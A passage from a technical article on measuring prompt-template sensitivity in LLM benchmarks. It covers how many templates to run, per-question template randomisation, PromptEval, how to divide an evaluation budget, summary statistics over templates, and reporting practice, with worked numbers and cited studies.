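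2. Define the space of variants, for example by listing the instructions, option labels and separators to combine.
3. Run a reference model under 100 variants and treat its mean and variance over these as the truth. Then compare subsets of 1, 2, 3 and more variants with this truth, and find the smallest size at which the subsets stay within the margin often enough.
4. Run every model under that many randomly drawn variants and show the spread of its scores as a box plot.

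The normal approximation gives a quick check on step 3. The mean over n templates misses the true mean by more than 1.645 × σt/√n in about 10 per cent of samples. Setting this equal to the margin gives

n ≈ (1.645 × σt / 0.01)²

If the template effects have a standard deviation σt of 0.03, the test needs about 24 templates. The number grows with the square of σt, so a σt of 0.01 requires 3 templates and a σt of 0.06 requires 97.

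With 500 questions, 24 templates mean 12,000 answers per model, which is more than the crossed design with ten templates needs. The recipe saves money only compared with running all 100 variants on every model. Stopping at ten templates widens the margin at the same risk to 1.6 points.

In step 3, Lior and colleagues discard the largest 5 per cent of the absolute errors and require the rest to stay within the margin. This allows a 5 per cent risk instead of the 10 per cent they chose, which raises the number of templates in the example from 24 to 35. They also draw the subsets from the same 100 variants that define the truth, which makes a large subset look more accurate than it is and lowers the number to about 26. The two effects nearly cancel in this example, but they would not for a very sensitive model. If σt is 0.07, a 5 per cent risk requires 188 templates, but the recipe would give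 about 66.

The margin for the variance has almost no effect, because the largest variance in the study is 0.0051 and even an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of the true value.

### The measured variances

Lior and colleagues applied the recipe to five models among the strongest in early 2025. The table shows each model's mean accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation over the variants in percentage points. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances they report, so GPT-4o's 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond correspond to a variance of 0.0009.

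| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 ± 3.0 | 47 ± 1.7 | 85 ± less than 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 ± 3.2 | 27 ± 1.0 | 79 ± 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 ± 7.1 | 37 ± 1.4 | 75 ± 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 ± 2.0 | 37 ± 7.0 | 86 ± less than 0.7 |
| Grok-3 | 47 ± 1.7 | 43 ± 1.4 | 86 ± 1.0 |

The normal approximation gives about 8 variants for Grok-3 on GPQA Diamond and about 138 for DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of reference model matters a great deal. Lior and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, which gives an estimate of 5 variants for MMLU. With 5 variants, the margin for DeepSeek-V3 would be 4.1 points instead of 1.

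They also found that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variants as Llama-3.3-70B, so it could stand in cheaply for the larger model, which cost them $420 to run, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other four. But the two Llama models come from the same developer, and nothing in the table suggests that a Llama model would reliably predict how many variants DeepSeek-V3 or Claude needs. It is safer to run a small pilot with every model and use the largest number that any of them needs.

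Some of the variance in the table does not come from the wording of the prompts. On SimpleQA, each variant was tested on a new random sample of 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 questions. At these accuracies, sampling alone would produce a variance of 0.0001 to 0.0002, which is all the variance in the results for Llama, DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1, and the others at 0.3 or less, so its figures contain more run-to-run noise. All the prompts included five solved examples, which usually lower prompt sensitivity, so a zero-shot test may need more templates than these figures suggest.

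The one-point margin covers only the error from the templates. If the 500 questions are a sample of the possible questions on a subject, the standard error with 24 templates is still 1.9 points, because adding templates does not reduce the error from sampling questions.

### Giving each question its own template

In per-question randomisation, the evaluator draws a template at random for each question separately and collects one answer per question, instead of running every question under every template. A 500-question test then needs 500 answers, as many as with a single template.

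Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, explain why this reduces the error. The variance of an average of N marks is

(sum of the N variances + sum of the N(N − 1) covariances) / N²

where the covariances measure how far each pair of marks moves together. In the worked example, with an accuracy of 0.6 and σt = 0.03, each mark has a variance of 0.24. If all questions share one template, any two marks also share its effect, which gives them a covariance of σt² = 0.0009. That is tiny for a single pair, but 500 questions form 249,500 ordered pairs:

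one template for all: (500 × 0.24 + 249,500 × 0.0009) / 500² = (120 + 225) / 250,000 = 0.00138

a template for each question: 500 × 0.24 / 500² = 120 / 250,000 = 0.00048

The standard errors are 3.7 and 2.2 points. A template that suits the model badly still lowers its score, but only on the questions that receive it, and favourable templates on other questions offset most of the loss.

This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of templates. With a pool of only ten, two questions have a one in ten chance of getting the same template, so the average covariance is 0.00009 and the standard error is 2.4 points. Pool size matters more on a large test. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points for an unlimited pool and 1.2 for a pool of ten. A grammar of formats can easily generate thousands of templates, but it is harder to write that many careful rewordings.

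| Design for 500 questions | Answers | Standard error, questions as a sample | Standard error, questions as the whole subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template for all | 500 | 3.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Random template per question, pool of ten | 500 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Random template per question, very large pool | 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| The same, with two answers per question | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Ten templates, crossed | 5,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

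Asking each question twice, with a newly drawn template each time, gives a slightly smaller error than the crossed design and requires only a fifth as many answers. The error is smaller because the randomised design averages over the effects of nearly a thousand different templates, while the crossed design reuses the same ten.

Randomisation also makes the published error bar correct. The usual formula gives 2.2 points, which is far too small when all the questions share one template. If each question instead gets a random template from a large pool, the scores on different questions are independent, as the formula assumes.

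### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the method on HellaSwag, BIG-bench Hard, MMLU-Pro and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. They used 100 questions from each test or each of its parts. Their prompts were few-shot, and they varied the task description, the prompt format, the option labels and the solved examples.

Randomisation lowered the correlation between marks on different questions from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, while the variance of a single mark stayed near 0.2. The covariance argument predicts this pattern, but the correlations seem too large. If all pairs of marks on HellaSwag had a correlation of 0.457, the scores of whole runs would have a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the differences between runs that Li and colleagues show are much smaller. The coefficients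 probably describe something narrower than the average over all pairs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Li and colleagues then measured how many runs an evaluator must average to bring the standard deviation of the mean down to 2 points. It took about 6.5 runs when only one factor varied from run to run, and about 3 when several factors varied and each question got its own settings. They conclude that their method needs less than half as many runs. However, the comparison changes both the number of factors varied and whether settings are randomised by question. Varying more factors reduced the standard deviation even without randomisation by question, so randomisation alone saves fewer runs.

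The gain from randomisation should also be larger on longer tests, because it removes the shared template effect but not the question-by-question noise, which makes up more of the variance on a short test. If the worked example had 100 fixed questions, randomisation would lower the variance of one run from 0.0017 to 0.0008, which halves the number of runs needed. With 500 questions, the variance would fall from 0.00106 to 0.00016, less than a sixth of its original value.

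### How often a comparison reverses

A more stable score matters mainly if it makes comparisons more reliable. Li and colleagues measure this with the observed reversal probability, the chance that the observed order of two models is the opposite of their true order. Let δ be the true difference in accuracy, σA and σB the standard deviations of the two models' scores over random settings, and ρ the correlation between those scores. Then

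reversal probability = Φ(−|δ| / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give the chance that the order is right.

Suppose model A is truly 3 points better than model B on the 500 questions of the worked example, and their template effects are unrelated. With one template for all questions, the observed difference has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the models appear in the wrong order 26 per cent of the time. Drawing a template at random for each question reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 points, and the order is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

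The true difference between real models is unknown, so Li and colleagues compute the probability for a range of differences up to 40 points and report the area under this curve. They did this for every pair among four open models, Llama3-8B, GLM4-9B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Randomisation reduced the area in all 20 comparisons, which covered four tests and either one factor or all four together:

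| What varied | BIG-bench Hard | Winogrande | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0.056 → 0.041 | 0.019 → 0.014 | 0.026 → 0.022 | 0.051 → 0.040 |
| Prompt format | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.049 → 0.030 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.045 → 0.040 |
| All four factors | 0.060 → 0.046 | 0.062 → 0.042 | 0.068 → 0.051 | 0.060 → 0.053 |

With all four factors, the area fell by between 12 per cent (MMLU-Pro) and 32 per cent (Winogrande). The area is proportional to the standard deviation of the difference between the models, and the number of runs needed is proportional to the square of that standard deviation. The smaller area therefore saves about a quarter to a half of the runs, which is useful but much less than in the worked example.

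### What randomisation gives up

A randomised test estimates the mean well but gives very little information about single templates. With a pool of ten, each template covers about 50 questions, so its accuracy has a standard error of 6.9 points, which is too large to detect differences of 3 points between templates. A broken template is also harder to spot. If the marking script can't read the answers to one template in ten, the score drops, but the wrong marks are scattered across the test. Recording the template next to each mark lets the evaluator check each template for such failures.

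Others can repeat a randomised test only if they know which template each question received, so evaluators have to publish the assignment, or at least the random seed and the template pool. They should also give every model the same assignment, so that any effect of a question-template pair that the models share cancels out when their scores are compared.

### Estimating the missing marks

Evaluators who want more than the mean accuracy, such as the median over 100 templates or the level that the worst 5 per cent of templates stay below, need an estimate for each template. PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, produces these estimates from marks on a small fraction of the 100 × J template-question pairs, where J is the number of questions.

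PromptEval uses a logistic model with one parameter for each template and one for each question:

P(Y(i, j) = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(i) − β(j))))

Here θ(i) is higher for templates that work well with the model under test, and β(j) is higher for harder questions. Educational researchers call this the Rasch model and use it for exams, with pupils in place of templates.

If θ is 0.5 for one template and 0.2 for another, the model has a 62 per cent chance of answering a question with β = 0 correctly with the first template and a 55 per cent chance with the second. On an easy question with β = −3, the chances are 97 and 96 per cent. The same difference in θ matters most on questions that are moderately difficult for the model, just as a shift in the margin between two options mainly changes the choice when the margin is small.

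Polo and colleagues first choose which marks to collect. They balance the choices across templates and questions, because choosing entirely at random would leave some templates with many marks and others with hardly any. At each step, they take one of the templates with the fewest marks so far, pick a question with the fewest marks among those the template has not yet covered, and run the model on that pair. They repeat this until the budget is used up, then fit the parameters by logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.

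The last step fills in the table. The estimated accuracy under template i is

S(i) ≈ (sum of the observed marks + sum of the predicted probabilities for all other questions) / J

For example, if a template has 8 observed marks, 5 of them correct, and the model's predicted probabilities for the other 492 questions add up to 290, its estimated accuracy is 295/500, or 59 per cent. Sorting the 100 estimates gives the whole distribution.

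A few hundred marks are too few to fit a separate parameter reliably for each of 100 templates. More elaborate versions make θ(i) depend on features of the template's text, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or on a numerical summary of its meaning. The estimate for a template with few marks then also uses the marks of similar templates.

### How well PromptEval works, and when

Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY, for which they already had complete tables of marks. They gave it between 200 and 1,600 marks per task and compared its estimates with the true distribution. All versions of PromptEval did much better than averaging each template's few observed marks, and the versions with text features did best.

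"Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs" concludes that PromptEval can estimate the quantiles of performance across 100 MMLU templates from as many answers as two to four runs with a single template would produce. On the whole test, that is about 28,000 to 56,000 answers instead of 1.4 million. With a fifth of the templates, 20 on MMLU, PromptEval was still better than simple averaging, but by less.

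Polo and colleagues needed only 200 marks for a good estimate of the median, but more for the extreme quantiles. Every mark helps to estimate the median because it carries information about the model's general performance. The level of the worst 5 per cent depends on only five of the 100 templates, which together receive about 10 of the 200 marks. Errors in the parameters also distort the extremes. The template with the lowest estimate often got hard questions or bad luck, so its estimated accuracy tends to be too low. The highest estimate tends to be too high for the opposite reason. If the text features miss what makes a template unusual, its estimate is instead too close to the rest.

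PromptEval's main assumption is that a template shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount. Real templates violate this assumption. For example, their rankings differ a lot between MMLU subjects, so Polo and colleagues fit the model to one subject at a time. Differences in how individual questions respond to a template matter less, because they partly cancel in the template's average. The proof that the estimates converge to the true distribution also assumes that the logistic model is correct and that the numbers of templates and questions both grow without limit, so it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for a real test with 20 templates and 100 questions.

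A simpler method from an overlapping group of researchers does better in some cases. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, ignore the individual questions and count only how many correct answers each template produced. They assume that the templates' true accuracies follow a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, and fit this mixture directly to the counts. They measure error as the average gap between the estimated and true quantiles.

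On all three benchmarks and at every budget, this method had a smaller error than PromptEval without text features, by 46 per cent on average. With 300 marks per MMLU subject, its error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for PromptEval without text features. PromptEval with text features was still more accurate on BIG-bench Hard, and on MMLU with larger budgets. The mixture describes the distribution without estimating 100 separate parameters, which explains much of its advantage when marks are scarce, but it does not adjust for the difficulty of the questions each template happened to receive.

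For most of the models that Polo and colleagues ran, the spread within a subject averaged about 10 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points among 100 templates. Even the smaller average error, 3.7 points, is larger than that, so 300 marks are enough to estimate roughly where the distribution lies but not how wide it is.

An evaluator who wants only the mean doesn't need either model. Balanced sampling gives every template the same weight, so the plain average of the collected scores estimates the mean with about the same error as per-question randomisation.

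### Dividing a budget

With K answers per question, each under a newly drawn template from a large pool, the variance of a model's score is

σq²/N + (σt² + σe²)/(NK)

where σq² is the variance between questions, σe² is the remainder, and N is the number of questions. An order of priorities follows from these terms.

Adding questions is better than adding answers per question, because new questions reduce both terms of the variance and extra answers reduce only the second. In the worked example, 5,000 answers give a standard error of 0.7 points if each answers a different question, but 1.8 points if they are ten answers to each of 500 questions.

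Once every question in the benchmark has been used, asking them again with new templates is better than repeating the same prompts, which takes as much compute and averages out only run-to-run noise.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts and mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On about 80 per cent of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so there was no variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent for the noisiest. Repeats would help more at a higher temperature, or on a test with more problems of middling difficulty.

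Messing found similar limits on AILuminate, a safety test in which LLM judges rate the responses. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each lowered the projected standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and lowered the error by only another 5 per cent. But most of the variance came from the judges, and less than half a per cent came from the wording of the prompt.

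The number of answers worth collecting per question depends on the purpose of the test. The table continues the worked example with 500 questions. For the difference between two models, it assumes that the models' template effects are unrelated and that their question effects have a correlation of 0.75, as before.

| Answers per question | Standard error, one model | Standard error, difference between two models |
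|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Collecting more than two or three answers per question does little to improve the estimate of a single model's score. Additional answers remain useful for longer when comparing models on the same questions, because most of the variance between questions cancels.

Miller's general rule is that more answers per question stop helping once the variance within questions, divided by the number of answers K, is much smaller than the variance between questions. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how the maintainers of a collection of more than 70 tests apply this rule. They run 100 random questions ten times each and calculate K from the results. Running each question once with each of ten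 templates would take the same number of runs and include the effect of wording in the calculation.

The rule changes when questions are expensive, as new and secret ones usually are. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats from the relative cost of a question and an answer. Applied to new templates instead of repeats, their formula becomes

K* = √((σt² + σe²)/σq² × cost of a question / cost of an answer)

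If writing and checking a question costs 50 times as much as one answer, K* is 5 for the worked example. For a comparison between two models, σq² shrinks to a quarter, so K* doubles to 10. Choosing a number somewhat above or below the optimum widens the interval only slightly. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, five repeats were best when a problem cost about 88 times as much as an answer. If problems were ten times as expensive, five repeats would give an interval only 1.3 per cent wider than the best choice would. If they were a tenth as expensive, it would be 9 per cent wider.

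However many templates each question gets, the evaluator should average the marks for each question and then compute the standard error from these averages. Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

A crossed design remains the right choice when the evaluator wants to publish a score for each template. With a budget of B answers and enough questions, the error is smallest at

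T = (σt/σq) × √B

templates. In the example, σt/σq is 0.03/0.4, so 5,000 answers are best spent on about five templates and 1,000 questions. The standard error is then 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for ten templates and 500 questions.

All these calculations need values for the variances, and a small pilot measures σt poorly. In the worked example, a pilot with 100 questions and ten templates would estimate σt² as 0.0009 with a standard error of about 0.0008, so an evaluator could hardly use it to tell a σt of 1 point from one of 4. This imprecision matters for the crossed design and for the number of templates in ReliableEval, which both depend directly on σt. It matters much less for per-question randomisation from a large pool, where the template effect adds only σt²/(NK) to the variance. Randomisation is therefore the best choice for an evaluator who wants a mean and has no reliable estimate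 of σt.

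## Mean, median, best or worst: how results over templates are summarised and published

After a crossed test, the evaluator has one accuracy per template for each model, S(1) to S(T), and most readers want a single number. Mizrahi and colleagues define three candidates. AvgP is the mean of the accuracies and MaxP is the highest of them. The third, the combined performance score, multiplies the two kinds of information together:

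CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

with accuracies written as fractions. The bracket is close to 1 if the model does almost as well on average as under its best template.

Evaluators also use the worst score, the median and other quantiles. A fifth of the templates score at or below the 20 per cent quantile, and the median is the 50 per cent quantile.

### Two models and six summaries

Here are two invented models with their accuracies under ten templates, in per cent, sorted from best to worst:

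```
Model A:  69  68  68  68  67  67  67  66  66  64
Model B:  78  75  74  73  72  70  66  60  52  40
```

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67 | 66 | A |
| Median | 67 | 71 | B |
| Best | 69 | 78 | B |
| 20 per cent quantile | 66 | 52 | A |
| Worst | 64 | 40 | A |
| CPS | 67.6 | 68.6 | B |

The mean is the expected accuracy when a user picks one of these ten wordings at random. It suits a general comparison of models, and Mizrahi and colleagues want developers to report it as standard for new models. The median is the accuracy that half of the wordings reach. Model B has the higher median because six of its templates beat model A's best result, but its worst templates score so low that its mean is below model A's.

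The best score is useful to a developer who will build one template into a product and can search for a good one. That developer should prefer model B, provided that its score stays near 78 per cent on new questions.

Someone who needs a guarantee will look at the worst score, but a new template can score lower than the worst of ten. An eleventh template from the same source has a one in eleven chance of doing so. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all such wordings score no lower than the worst one tested, an evaluator needs 59 templates, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. A low quantile is often more useful than the worst score, which a single broken template can determine.

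Mizrahi and colleagues recommend CPS for choosing a model for a platform with many applications, where both peak performance and robustness matter. But a model's CPS can fall when its scores improve. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent under the best of ten templates and averages 40 per cent across all ten, so its CPS is 0.80 × 0.60 = 48 per cent. If a new version scores 90 per cent under that template and the same as before under the other nine, its mean rises to 41 per cent but its CPS falls to 0.90 × 0.51 = 46 per cent. Publishing the best and the mean separately avoids this and adds only one number.

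Real results also change order with the summary. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025), in *Evalita-LLM*, present a benchmark of ten Italian tasks and give every multiple-choice task six templates. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they compare two anonymous models:

| Summary | LLM-1 | LLM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 70.3 | 68.3 |
| Mean | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| CPS | 62.6 | 63.3 |

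Here CPS agrees with the mean, whereas in the invented example it agreed with the best score. The test has only 400 sentence pairs, so gaps of two points could be due to chance.

The individual scores are more informative than the three summaries, which don't show that LLM-1 probably gave the same answer every time under three of the six templates. It scored exactly 55 per cent under each of those templates, which is what a model gets by answering "yes" to every pair, because 220 of the 400 correct answers are "yes".

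### Why the spread misleads

Many studies measure prompt sensitivity by the spread, the gap between the best and worst template's scores. This gap depends on how many templates the evaluator tried, even if all of them are equally good.

Suppose a model has the same true accuracy under each of 100 templates, and the evaluator runs them all on the same 100 questions. Because the questions are the same, their difficulty doesn't contribute to the differences between the templates' scores. Those differences come only from the remainder in the worked example, whose variance of 0.0791 gives each score a chance error with a standard deviation of √(0.0791 / 100), or 2.8 points. The highest and lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution are 5.0 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap between the best and worst templates is about 14 points. An evaluator could easily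 mistake this gap for strong prompt sensitivity, although the choice of template has no effect on true accuracy.

The table gives the expected spread for different numbers of templates. The last column adds real template effects with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Templates | No template effects, 100 questions | No template effects, 500 questions | Real effects, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
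| 2 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 16.3 |

Two studies of the same model on the same test could therefore report a spread of 10 points with ten templates and 16 points with 100. Spreads from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same number of templates and the same number of questions.

The standard deviation across templates does not grow with the number of templates. The evaluator can also correct it for noise by subtracting σe²/N from its square, as in the earlier estimate of σt². In the case without template effects, the observed standard deviation would be about 2.8 points and the corrected one close to zero.

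### Confirming the best template on new questions

The template with the highest score is usually a good one, but it has usually been lucky too. With real template effects of 3 points and 100 questions, the scores have a standard deviation of √(9 + 7.9) = 4.1 points. The best of 100 templates is then 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, a lead of 10.3 points. The share of this lead that comes from the template itself is

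σt² / (σt² + σe²/N) = 9 / 16.9 = 53 per cent

or 5.5 points. If the model's mean is 60 per cent, the developer sees about 70 per cent for the chosen template, and should expect about 65 on new questions. With 500 questions the disappointment is only about 1.2 points.

Trying more templates also raises the best score, even when the templates make no difference. On a test of 100 questions, the best of ten such templates beats the mean by 4.3 points on average, and the best of 100 by 7.1. A developer who tries 100 templates for its own model and ten for a competitor's therefore gains almost three points from the extra attempts alone.

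Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen template on a new sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same advice. It is joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance describes tuning on the questions used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score.

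This split gives imprecise estimates on a short test. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, which gives a standard error of 6.9 points at an accuracy of 60 per cent. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator can also choose the template on one half of the questions and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every question then counts towards the result, but no question is used to score a template it helped to choose.

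### Published practice since 2021

The use of several templates goes back at least to two models from 2021 that were trained to follow instructions. Google's researchers tested one of them, their model FLAN, with up to ten templates per dataset. They reported the mean score and, separately, the test score of the template that did best on development data. Mizrahi and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for reporting the best score.

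The paper introducing the language model T0 reports the median score across templates and the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It does not select a best template, because using labelled examples to choose the wording would mean the evaluation was no longer zero-shot.

Later benchmarks did not settle on one of these summaries. LMENTRY uses the mean over three templates, which still has a standard error of 1.7 points from the wording if template effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. For JMedBench, Jiang and colleagues chose the best of four templates. Choosing the best inflates scores by chance, but only modestly on their larger tests. If the four templates were equally good, the inflation would be about 0.7 points on their medical licensing test, which has 1,600 questions.

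Magnini and colleagues calculate the best, the mean and CPS for every model. They then apply the same formulas to the templates, computing each one's worst, mean and best accuracy over six models to decide which to keep. They drop templates that work for none of the models. Using fewer templates saves computation, since a full run takes between 14 and 29 hours on one graphics processor, but this method fits the set of templates to the six models used to select it.

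Some of their six templates list the answer options and others do not, a difference that no summary can correct for. On a test of frequently asked questions, LLM-5 scored 28.9 per cent with the bare question and 98.0 per cent with a template that listed the options. A mean over all six therefore depends mainly on how many of them list the options.

Sadrieh reports the worst, average and best scores together. For Llama3.2-1B, training on all available templates instead of one raised the worst score from 0.47 to 0.65, the average from 0.58 to 0.70 and the best from 0.65 to 0.72. A table of only the best scores would have shown a gain of 0.07, less than half the gain in the worst score.

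### One template in tools and leaderboards

Most published scores still come from a single template, and different tools use different ones under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI compared four open-source implementations of GPQA Diamond:

| Tool | What the template asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Ends with "Let's think step by step:" | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the answer letter | 0.5 |
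| Groq's openbench | A last line with the answer letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The final answer as a letter | 1.0 |

Epoch AI then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss under different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. The differences were not significant on 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the same implementation. Epoch AI also found that developers' published scores on this test now match independent results. One template may therefore be enough for this model and test, but the results don't rule out template effects of a few points, which would matter in a close comparison.

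On other tests, the default wording sometimes gives a score that is far from typical. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning. It compares published scores from MTEB, a widely used benchmark for such models, with the distribution of scores over many prompts. Several published scores for the BGE family of models were near the bottom of their distributions, while a Qwen3 model's published score on MIRACL, a document search test, was near the top. A leaderboard with one prompt per model can thus understate one model's performance and overstate another's.

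### Ten wordings for an image classifier

In *MYOPIA*, published in October 2026, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues tested three models that accept images as well as text. One test used 901 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and another used 1,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10. They wrote ten versions of the zero-shot instruction, all asking for a single class number, and ran them at a temperature of 0.7. The main table gives only the scores for version 0, but the supplement gives the scores for all ten, so readers can see how much the choice of which score to report matters. The medians here are calculated from the scores in the supplement.

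| Test and model | Version 0 | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, GPT-4o | 71.1 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| Traffic signs, LLaMA-3.2 11B | 37.1 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 6.0 |
| Traffic signs, Qwen-VL Max | 47.1 | 35.8 | 45.8 | 5.6 |
| Objects, GPT-4o | 87.9 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Objects, LLaMA-3.2 11B | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 36.1 |
| Objects, Qwen-VL Max | 77.6 | 71.0 | 77.7 | 50.1 |

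The GPT-4o figures for traffic signs cover eight versions of the prompt, because two runs stopped early. The scores have a spread of 25 points. Even if all the variance in the marks for individual images were noise, eight equally good versions tested on 901 images would have an expected spread of only about 5 points, so the wording clearly had an effect.

On traffic signs, version 0 was the best for all three models. If the models' results were unrelated, a version picked in advance would be best for all three about once in 800 cases (8 × 10 × 10), so version 0 probably had an advantage that applied to all of them. On the object pictures, it was close to the mean for GPT-4o, below it for LLaMA and above it for Qwen-VL.

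The two Qwen-VL rows show how far the mean and the median can diverge. On traffic signs, seven versions scored between 45.8 and 47.1 per cent, and the other three scored 5.6, 11.9 and 17.3. These three failures lower the mean by ten points but do not affect the median. Mesabah and colleagues suspect that in the most extreme drops the model did not keep to the answer format, and their script counts an unreadable answer as wrong. Publishing the median here hides the failures, while the mean may include errors made by the marking script. Reading some of the failed answers would show whether the model answered wrongly or the script could not read its answers.

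The choice of summary also affects the paper's main comparison. Mesabah and colleagues tested whether models classify images better when they answer a series of simpler questions that narrow down the possible classes. With version 0, direct classification beat this stepwise method for every model and test. On traffic signs, GPT-4o scored 71.1 per cent with direct classification and 57.7 per cent with the stepwise method. With the mean over the versions, direct classification's lead shrinks from 13.4 points to 2.0, and half of its eight versions do worse than the stepwise method. For LLaMA the order reverses, with 16.6 per cent for direct classification and 33.2 per cent for the stepwise method.

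This reversal does not prove that the stepwise method is better for LLaMA, because the researchers ran that method with only one wording. They compared its single score, which may be unusually high or low, with the other method's mean over different wordings. A fair test would vary the wording of both methods and compare their means.

### Official guidance

The International Network's guidance recommends matching the statistic to the purpose, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. It also says evaluators should keep the prompt templates with the logs, record every change made during tuning, and publish a measure of uncertainty. It recommends several trials per question to reduce uncertainty, but treats prompt wording mainly as something to hold constant in comparisons or to tune when testing a model's best performance.

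The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and the International Network still cited the draft in its own July document. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and notes that analysis and reporting are the last of their three stages.

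According to Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban ask researchers to publish at least the exact template, the settings for generating answers, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining scores. If a ranking reverses under reasonable changes to the prompt, they want researchers to report that instead of presenting one order as correct.

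### What a report should state

For a result over several templates, readers need the following information:

- **The templates in full**, with any system message, the order of the answer options and the temperature. A description such as "standard prompt" is not enough to repeat the test.
- **Their number**, including any that the evaluator tried and discarded. Without this, nobody can judge a best score or a spread.
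- **How the evaluator chose them.** This covers who or what wrote them, the rule for excluding unsuitable ones, and whether the evaluator fixed that rule before seeing any scores.
- **The assignment to questions**, either crossed or randomised by question, with the random seed for a randomised test.
- **The marker**, meaning log-likelihood scoring, answer extraction or an LLM judge with its own prompt. The share of unreadable answers under each template belongs here too.
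- **The statistic.** For a best score, the report should also identify the questions that served to choose the template and those that served to score it.
- **The error bar and what it covers**, which may be new runs, new questions, new templates or a combination of these.

For the worked example of 500 questions, most of this fits into a few lines: "Mean accuracy was 60 per cent over ten rewordings of one instruction, all written before testing and run on the same 500 questions. Answers were extracted by rule, and under 1 per cent were unreadable with each template. The standard error is 2.1 points for new questions and new rewordings, or 1.0 point for new rewordings on these questions." If an appendix lists the ten accuracies, readers can also work out the median, the worst score or any other summary they need.

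## How the order of models depends on the template

A template effect shared by all models cancels out when they are compared, so only the model-by-template interaction can change their order. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent and model B 66 per cent under one template. If a new template raises A's score by 1 point and B's by 7, B leads by 73 to 71. The average gain is 4 points, and the interaction of −3 points for A and +3 for B reverses the order.

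### Sixteen open models and hundreds of paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They ran 16 open models, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, on 39 tasks from LMENTRY, BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite. They tested each template on 100 questions, which produced about 6.5 million answers. BIG-bench Hard was too difficult for most of the models, so they ran only the 11 largest on it and added an example of the answer format to every prompt.

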